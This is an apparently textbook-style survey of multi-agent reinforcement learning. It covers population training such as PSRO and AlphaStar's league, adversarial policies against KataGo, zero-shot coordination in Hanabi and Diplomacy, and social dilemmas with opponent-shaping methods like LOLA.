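1. Start each player with one policy, such as choosing moves at random.
2. Play the existing policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in its own right, in which a move is the choice of a policy, and compute how often each player should use each policy.
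4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those frequencies.
5. Add the new policies to the table and go back to step 2.

The frequencies chosen in step 3 determine the kind of training. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives ordinary self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. Using the Nash equilibrium of the table gives an older method called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, double oracle first adds paper. The equilibrium of the two-policy table is to play paper every time, so it adds scissors next. The equilibrium of the three-policy table is to play each a third of the time, which no policy can beat, so the algorithm stops.

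It had to find every strategy in the game before it could stop, which is harmless with three strategies but impossible with the number in Go. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents may play badly in situations those opponents never create, so they give every old policy at least a small chance of being chosen. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics, which takes a lot of computation. Still, the method can work well where cycles dominate. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops among battlefields, and on a smoothed variant. Training against the equilibrium of the population greatly outperformed self-play in both.

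### AlphaStar's league

The best-known large-scale use of a population is AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the video game StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. *AlphaStar* (2019) describes plain self-play as prone to forgetting, meaning that an agent keeps improving against its current self but can no longer beat an old version. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play wasn't enough either.

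In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore trained a league of agents with different roles. All the agents first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games, and the league regularly stored frozen copies of them as additional opponents.

- Main agents have to beat everyone. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past members of the league. The remaining 15% go to old opponents they can no longer beat and to past exploiters.
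- Main exploiters play only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. Once one beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league stores a copy and resets it to the imitation stage.
- League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. They face the whole league and sometimes start over.

The league picks past opponents more often if the agent finds them hard to beat. If the agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight is (1 − x) raised to some power. With a power of 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. If all past opponents were equally likely to appear, a rare but effective counter-strategy would come up in so few games that the agent could ignore it with little loss.

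An exploiter can rely on a trick that would fail against most opponents, as long as the trick exposes a flaw that the main agent must then fix. The league ran for 44 days with 12 learning agents and produced almost 900 stored players. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments to measure what each part contributed. Without exploiters, the main agents reached a test rating of 1,540. Main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and league exploiters to 1,824. Another comparison supports the warning about ratings. Pure self-play reached 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and past opponents. But in each agent's worst result against its own past versions, self-play won only 46% of games on average, while the mixture won 71%. The league was not enough on its own to master StarCraft, since training without any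 human data gave a rating of just 149.

AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, so opponents could not prepare for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiters trained towards specific goals were much better than AlphaStar's exploiters at finding weaknesses.

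### The spinning top

Self-play worked so well in chess and Go that it would be hard to explain if every game were full of cycles at every level. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture a game's strategies arranged by height, with the strongest at the top, and the width at each height showing how much cycling there is among strategies of similar strength. They propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, with few ways to play perfectly, few ways to lose to everybody, and a huge number of ways to be mediocre. On this view, a learner needs a varied population while it is in the wide middle, and less variety as it climbs.

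Their proof that the middle is wide uses Go strategies that settle the winner with a prearranged table. Each player starts by placing stones in its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number of about 1,000 bits. Each then looks up the two numbers in the table, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof shows that enormous cycles exist but not that a learner would run into them.

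The evidence for the narrow top is empirical. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players per game for a range of small games, mostly by running standard search programs with different depths and random seeds. They found the Nash equilibrium of each game's payoff table, removed the strategies it used, and repeated this until none were left. The removed groups were small at the top and bottom and large in the middle. Games invented for theorists, such as Blotto, did not have this shape. In simple learning experiments, small populations got stuck in cycles, while populations above a critical size usually reached the best strategy. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar pattern in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycling at middle ratings.

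Both samples consist mainly of players trying to play well in general. Neither is likely to contain a strategy designed to beat only one particular strong player, so the samples could make the top look narrower than it is.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such strategies against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. They froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it, a procedure they call victim-play. The adversary could look ahead using KataGo's network to predict its replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Because an adversary with a random network almost always loses to KataGo, it first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

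The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

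This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally, so the three form a cycle.

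An opponent's results give a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent does at least as well. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and we assume that perfect play by both sides would average 0, KataGo's exploitability when it searches 4,096 positions per move is at least 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since beaten several other Go programs the same way.

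Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the claim that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. Defenders of the spinning top could reply that its narrow tip lies close to perfect play and that KataGo was never near it. This reply preserves the shape but makes the hypothesis much less useful in practice, because a developer who sees a program beat every professional cannot conclude that it is beyond the cycles. In the strict version of the model, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so KataGo, the adversary and the amateur would all have to be in the same layer.

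### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start some of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. In the second, more thorough approach, an adversary and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

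Each defence then faced a newly trained or further trained adversary. The win rates below are for defenders that examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Self-play from positions with rings (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds against a learning adversary | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. KataGo's extra training stopped the original adversary completely, and the nine-round defender could usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But its training did not carry over to new variants. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, though only 4% when it examined 4,096. Humans find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against.

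Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. An opponent with the same strength and habits may never build the ring that would expose the mistake. They suggest PSRO as a possible remedy but did not test it. The nine-round experiment gives some reason for caution about that remedy, because its adversary played much the same role as a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league, but the experiment used only a single line of attackers. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a way to produce varied attackers with less computing power might change the result.

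### Plain self-play in Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also challenges the case for populations, but from the opposite direction. It describes an agent trained for an online strategy game in which two players expand armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Both players move at once and see only the area around their own territory. The agent started from random weights and trained only against its current self, receiving 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It used no human games and no league, even though hidden information and simultaneous moves tend to produce cycles, which would seem to make the game poorly suited to self-play.

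The recipe still had some helpful additions. Training started with the two bases close together, because a random policy rarely finds a distant one. A bonus for unpredictability kept the policy from narrowing too early. The version that played in public used an average of the network's weights over roughly the last 1,000 training iterations. In later training, this average beat the newest weights at every checkpoint, by about 65 Elo points on average. Straka and colleagues suggest that it keeps some skill against opponents that the current policy no longer meets. If so, it provides some of the benefit of training a population with little extra computation, although averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies and has no comparable guarantee.

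The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, then played on the game's public ladder for two months. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier learned agent trained with human data, extra rewards and a small population, and lost the other because of a connection failure.

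Straka and colleagues point to two related results from 2026. Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability directly and found that well-tuned policy gradients matched or beat PSRO and similar methods on standard hidden-information games. A regularised form of self-play also reached superhuman level in the much larger board game Stratego. These results suggest that plain self-play was often just badly tuned in earlier comparisons.

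### What a ladder can measure

A ladder measures average results against the people who play on it, and the Generals.io evidence is good for that purpose. Straka and colleagues recalculated ratings from all 173,776 ranked games in the period, and the agent came first under every method they tried. The size of its lead over the second-best player is less certain. Using the version of Elo that gives the most weight to recent games, they estimated a 25% chance that some other player was at least as strong.

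The ladder provides very little information about exploitability. An opponent establishes a lower bound above zero only if it wins more than it loses, and neither of the two top humans did. A record like this fits either a policy that nobody can exploit or one whose weakness nobody has found. KataGo had an undiscovered weakness for years. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the ring before their adversary did.

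The Generals.io agent faced a tougher test than AlphaStar in one respect. The same frozen policy played for months, every game was publicly recorded, and the strongest human played against it 256 times. If it had a weakness that good players could easily find, their results should have improved. After the two-month period, the agent won 12 of its 15 games against the top two humans. That is a small sample, but it shows no sign of people learning to beat the agent.

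A direct test would freeze the agent and train an adversary against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. Straka and colleagues report no such attempt. The test should take little compute. The adversary that beat KataGo needed 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the same share of this agent's 672 processor-hours is about 94. A successful attack would reveal a weakness that two months of ladder play had not exposed. Failure would be less conclusive, since a better adversary might still succeed, but it would be stronger evidence about exploitability than another ten weeks in first place.

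## Coordination within teams and with strangers

A trained policy can be tested against an opponent that looks for weaknesses or alongside an unfamiliar teammate. A policy that no opponent can exploit can still fail with an unfamiliar teammate.

Researchers use the word "coordination" for three things. Division of labour means that teammates do different jobs because the reward depends on the team's total, as when hiders in a hide-and-seek game fetch separate boxes for one fort. Anticipation means acting on a prediction of another agent's next move, as when a driver brakes for a car that is about to pull out. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, such as driving on the left, and it works only if everyone follows the same one. A British driver in France can still anticipate what other cars will do, but has to switch to driving on the right.

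### Training together, acting alone

A single controller could choose every move for a team. Amato (2024) points out in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that such a controller needs fast, free and perfect communication during play, and that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten moves each, for example, have 100,000 joint moves. At the other extreme, each agent can learn separately while its teammates' behaviour keeps changing.

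Centralised training with decentralised execution, which the hide-and-seek agents used, is a compromise between the two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant approach to cooperative problems and writes the policy and the critic as

$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

On the left, agent i picks its action based on its own observation. On the right, a critic estimates the return from the full state s and everyone's actions. The critic is no longer needed after training.

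A critic like this can estimate how much one agent's action contributed. A method called COMA compares the action the agent took with the actions it might have taken, while holding its teammates' actions fixed:

$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid o_i)\, Q(s, a', a_{-i})$$

Suppose one robot pushes a crate while another waits, and the critic estimates a 0.8 chance of success. The estimate would fall to 0.2 if the first robot also waited, but would stay at 0.8 if the second robot also pushed. If each robot is equally likely to push or wait, the estimate averages 0.5 over the first robot's two actions and 0.8 over the second's. The first robot therefore gets a credit of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the second gets 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. A plain shared reward would have reinforced both actions.

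This makes learning less noisy but doesn't change the average direction of the update. In the three-move cooperative game described earlier, the pair would still drift towards a payoff of 4 instead of 10.

### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained DeepMind agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to theirs. Games last five minutes, each on a newly generated map. The agents received the screen's pixels and their game points, and each learned independently, without a central critic.

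The researchers trained 30 agents at once, drawing teammates and opponents of similar skill from this population. A baseline agent rewarded only for winning or losing learned nothing, because that signal was too rare. Each agent therefore had an internal reward, a set of weights on 13 scoring events such as picking up a flag. Reinforcement learning maximised the internal reward, while a slower evolutionary process replaced agents that did poorly with altered copies of better ones, including their reward weights. Early in training, the agents' weight on picking up the flag was large. Later it fell, and the weights on tagging opponents and preventing captures doubled.

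Midway through the 450,000 training games, agents often followed a teammate, but they later mostly stopped and defended their home base more often. One unit in the network was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag.

A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players. Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, practised against one fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games. Some of the agents' advantage came from speed and accuracy, since they reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit 80% of their tags, compared with 48%. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did.

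The agents could also play alongside people they had never played with before. In the main tournament, which was separate from the testers' games, humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. This is weak evidence of coordination, because a strong player can help a team without adapting to its partner. But it shows that the agents' play didn't depend entirely on familiar teammates.

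### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Games last about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 decisions per hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which trained for ten months with a network of about 159 million weights. The latest policy played itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the rest.

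Besides rewarding a win, the designers rewarded events such as gaining gold and penalised others, such as losing health. They then had to decide how much of one hero's reward the others should share, which they controlled with a number τ called team spirit:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Here ρ_i is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0.3 the first hero receives 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. At τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. The ultimate goal is the team's success, but full sharing makes it hard for an agent early in training to learn which of its own actions helped. OpenAI Five therefore started at 0.3 and moved to 1 during training. The finished team concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do.

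In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. The game was restricted to 17 of the 117 heroes, and the system's item purchases followed hand-written rules.

The match was an easier test of coordination than it looks, because copies of one network controlled all five heroes and each copy received nearly the same information. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that sharing information this completely makes Dota 2 equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game. The heroes divided the work and timed their attacks together, but they never had to predict what a differently trained teammate would do.

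### Racing drones

Racing drones have no teammates, but they all lose if they collide. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones in simulation and then raced up to four real ones around a 75-metre indoor circuit at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. The researchers used a league similar to AlphaStar's, in which the learner faced its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise faced policies from a fixed pool of 20. Four of these had trained alone and ignored other drones, and the other sixteen came from groups of four drones that had learned together.

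In simulated four-drone races, policies trained alone were the fastest, averaging 4.93 seconds a lap, and took the most first places, but they failed to finish most races. When four copies of such a policy raced each other, they all took the same line and had an 85% chance of a collision at the first gate. The league policy averaged 4.96 seconds a lap and finished more often than any other type. In tests with one to eight identical drones, it crashed 23% of the time, compared with 78% for policies trained alone. However, it had trained with four drones at a time, and with eight on the track it completed only 56% of the race on average.

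The drones also learned to anticipate one another's movements. During one real overtaking manoeuvre, the critic gave low values to the space around the other drones and to the space ahead of them that they were about to enter. The overtaking drone kept clear of both areas as it passed. Such manoeuvres were rare because all the drones flew close to the fastest possible line.

The reward penalised a drone for coming within 20 centimetres of another and again for hitting it, so collision avoidance isn't emergent in the sense used here, although Geles and colleagues present the safe flying as a product of self-play without explicit safety constraints. When they reduced the proximity penalty, the drones flew faster and crashed more. Anticipation fits that description better, since the drones weren't explicitly rewarded for predicting where others would go.

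The drones also raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the drones always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. With three drones in the race, the drones averaged 92% and Schaepper 58%. Schaepper usually trailed and took risks to catch up, so the drones had few occasions to give way to a human, and the races are better evidence of the drones' speed and reliability than of their coordination with people.

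In one of the comparison methods, four drones learned together, each with its own network. They hardly ever collided, because they had settled on different lines through the course. But each had learned to fly with particular partners, so when copies of any one of them raced each other, average completion fell to about 60%.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem to a small game. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten identical levers. They each get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise.

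At first, each player pulls every lever about 10% of the time. Suppose that, by chance, one of them pulls lever 3 in 11% of games. Lever 3 is now the other player's best choice, so training makes that player pull it more often too, which makes it an even better choice for the first player. Before long, both always pull lever 3. A second pair, starting from different random numbers, might end up on lever 7. If the two pairs then swapped partners, each new pair would have one player pulling lever 3 and the other pulling lever 7.

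| | Partner from pair 1 | Partner from pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player from pair 1** | 1 | 0 |
| **Player from pair 2** | 0 | 1 |

Both pairs had a perfect score and had reached a Nash equilibrium, so further training wouldn't have changed anything. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, but there is no such guarantee in a cooperative game when the partner comes from another equilibrium. A larger population doesn't necessarily help, since thirty players who train together can all settle on lever 3.

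Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for playing well with a new partner without practicing together. They assume that the designers of the two agents can agree on a training method but not on a convention. In their example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. If the levers are identical and a match earns 1 point, strangers can expect no more than 0.1. If a match on one lever earns only 0.9, self-play will never settle on that lever, because the other nine earn more. But it is the best choice for strangers, because it is the only lever they can both single out. If both pick at random from the other nine, they earn an average of 1/9, or about 0.11.

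Their method, Other-Play, finds the 0.9 lever by changing what self-play maximises:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

J is the expected return and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged, here a shuffle of the nine equal levers. If an agent always pulls lever 3, its partner is now equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the agent earns 0.11 on average. If the agent pulls the 0.9 lever, its partner does too, because shuffling the other levers doesn't affect that one.

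### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and lose a life for each card played out of order. A hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank and uses up a limited team resource. Good players also infer meaning from a partner's choice of hint, so they need conventions. The colours are interchangeable, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways to relabel them.

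Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, the strongest learning method for Hanabi at the time. They trained twelve agents with each version, using different random seeds and network designs, and then paired agents from different runs.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
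| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The second column hardly varies, so the usual way of scoring Hanabi agents would not have shown the difference. In one mismatched pair of SAD agents, the first hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Card prediction, an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether a card can be played, helped more than Other-Play did alone. It probably tied the agents' moves more closely to facts about the cards, which are the same for every partner.

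Twenty members of a board game club, none of them experts, then each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high score with similar agents did not guarantee a high score with humans.

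Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on the labels. A rule like "any colour hint means play your fifth card" survives because it works however the colours are shuffled, and one of the trained agents used this rule. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to find. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn a broader set of equivalences from play in Hanabi.

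Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, use a method that does not rely on symmetries. The first level of agent learns to play with a partner that moves at random, the second learns to play with the first, and so on. A random partner has no conventions for the first level to learn. Hu and colleagues had tried this approach earlier, but agents from separate runs never scored much above 2 points together. Cui and colleagues made it competitive by training all the levels at the same time.

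Scores within a team have kept rising. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports new records for two to five players, achieved with self-play and search. But a higher score within a team doesn't show how well an agent would play with a stranger, just as SAD's 23.97 didn't.

### Diplomacy without messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Players usually need help to take territory. A player can order a unit to support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and must guess from earlier moves who will help whom and where.

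In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play from random weights. In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one agent among six copies of another, so an equal share was 14.3%.

| Single agent | Six others | Single agent's score |
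|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

SearchBot, which learned from human games, did terribly among copies of DORA, but DORA also scored below an equal share among copies of SearchBot. Weak play by DORA at the full game is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the last two rows show two runs of the same method each doing badly among copies of the other. This is most likely because the runs had settled on different habits about whom to support and where, as the two pairs did with their levers. DORA still scored 22.8%, above an equal share, among six copies of DipNet, a weaker imitator of human play.

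Starting from a policy that imitates humans helps, but ordinary self-play then drifts away from it. In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues added a penalty for drifting, so that each player i maximises

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here u is the expected score, τ is a fixed model of human play, and the KL term measures how far the agent's policy departs from τ. The smaller λ is, the more freely the agent can depart from human play to raise its score. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, assumes during planning that players vary in how closely they follow human habits, but uses a small λ for its own moves. Cicero, a later agent that also negotiated in English, planned in a similar way.

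In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants with at least five games, and DORA came 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. Three expert players also judged the agents' games without knowing which agent was which, and each said they would most like to cooperate with a version of Diplodocus.

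## Cooperation and defection when interests partly conflict

Two Diplomacy players can both gain by supporting each other's attacks, but each may gain more by accepting help and giving none. This is a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but individuals have a reason to defect.

### Greed and fear

Four payoffs define a two-player social dilemma. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. In the prisoner's dilemma given earlier, they are 3, 1, 5 and 0. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, require that

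$$R > P, \quad R > S, \quad 2R > T + S, \quad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

The third condition means that players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The last condition covers two motives for defecting: greed (T > R) and fear of being the only cooperator (P > S). Players have both motives in the prisoner's dilemma. They have only greed in Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, and only fear in stag hunt, in which a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing.

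In these games a player cooperates with a single move. But fishing sustainably takes a season of decisions, so no single cast of the net is cooperation or defection. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma, in which cooperation and defection are policies. They classify trained policies as cooperating or defecting by a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and then pair them in the game. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the average long-run payoffs satisfy the conditions above.

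### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam that removes its rival from the game for a while after two hits. Hits earn no points, but the shooter has all the apples to itself while the rival is gone. Leibo and colleagues trained independent agents, each treating the other as part of the environment, for 40 million steps. The agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when the rival was removed for longer, and they hardly fired at all when apples were very plentiful.

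That peaceful behaviour is weak evidence of cooperation. The apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent lost nothing by leaving its rival alone.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, the other is also rewarded if it is close enough, and the reward is larger than for a lone capture. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when they could be further apart and still receive it.

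Gathering and Wolfpack can both produce prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the fact that aggression is the harder behavior to learn in Gathering, while cooperation is harder in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples, which hardly depends on the rival. Hunting together is more complex than hunting alone because an agent has to keep track of its partner. A payoff table doesn't include this difference in difficulty, so it can't be used to predict whether a more capable learner will cooperate more or less.

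### Harvest and Cleanup

Harvest and Cleanup extend the problem to larger groups. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. In the version described in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), an empty spot with at least three apples close by has a 5% chance of growing a new one at each step. With one apple nearby the chance is 0.5%, and with none it is zero, so a group that picks a patch clean loses it for the rest of the episode.

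Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, 2017) trained independent agents in an earlier version, where a beam could remove an agent for 25 steps. At first the agents wandered at random, and the apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the map. At the low point they collected less than half as many as when they moved at random.

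From about episode 1,500 the total harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. It recovered because the agents had learned to shoot each other with the beam, which left fewer of them picking apples at any one time, rather than because they had learned restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. In another experiment only one of twelve agents had a beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside it.

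In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if some agents remove waste from a river elsewhere, and agents can't collect apples while they are cleaning. Each agent collects more apples by staying in the field while others clean, but if they all stay, no apples grow. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, independent policy-gradient agents failed to reach good collective outcomes in either game.

Hughes and colleagues then changed the agents' rewards. For agent i in a group of N, they subtracted penalties for earning less or more than the others:

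$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The α term resembles envy and the β term guilt. In the games, r is an average of recent rewards. With the guilt penalty, groups of five agents learned to play Cleanup with two of them cleaning regularly. In Harvest, a single agent with the envy penalty could keep the group's harvesting sustainable by fining the others, although the fines greatly reduced the group's reward. Both penalties come soon after the selfish act, and delaying them removed the benefit.

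These agents cooperate partly because their designers put a concern for equality into the reward. They are also easy to exploit, so the guilt penalty, which lowers an agent's reward when it earns more than others, worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

### Why independent learners defect

In any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever its partner does. When two independent learners play the game repeatedly, training therefore makes both defect more often, until each gets a reward of only 1 per round.

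The repeated game has better equilibria. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Against such a player, always cooperating earns 3 per round, while always defecting earns 5 once and 1 per round after that. But cooperation earns more than defection only if the partner already responds to what the agent does. Two randomly initialised policies hardly respond to each other, so training gives neither much incentive to start cooperating.

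In a large group, each agent also bears only part of the damage it does. Suppose that picking an apple prevents three later ones from growing. A lone agent gains 1 and loses 3, so it does better to wait, and Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent did learn to harvest sustainably. If twelve agents share the later apples equally, the picker loses only 0.25, which is less than the 1 it gains. The loss also comes long after the picking, which makes it harder for the learner to connect the two.

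### Learning to influence another learner

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule called LOLA that takes the other agent's learning into account. It was the first method of opponent shaping, which means choosing one's own updates so as to steer what another agent learns. ("Opponent" here includes partners.)

Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected returns and θ₁ and θ₂ their weights. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. LOLA works in three steps:

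1. Agent 1 predicts the other's next learning step, Δθ₂ = η∇V₂, where the gradient is with respect to θ₂ and η is the other's learning rate.
2. It estimates its own return after that step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
3. It works out how changing θ₁ would raise that return, including the effect of θ₁ on Δθ₂.

For small steps, with δ as agent 1's own learning rate, the update is

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

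The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second term, one factor measures how agent 1 would benefit from a change in the other agent's weights, and the other factor measures how agent 1's weights affect the direction of that change.

A simplified repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how this leads to reciprocity. Agent 1's two weights are its probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Both start at 0.5, and the partner cooperates at random half the time. With the payoffs above and η = 0.1, the pressure on each probability, before multiplying by δ, is as follows.

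| Agent 1's probability of cooperating | Ordinary gradient | LOLA's extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the partner cooperated | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| After the partner defected | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

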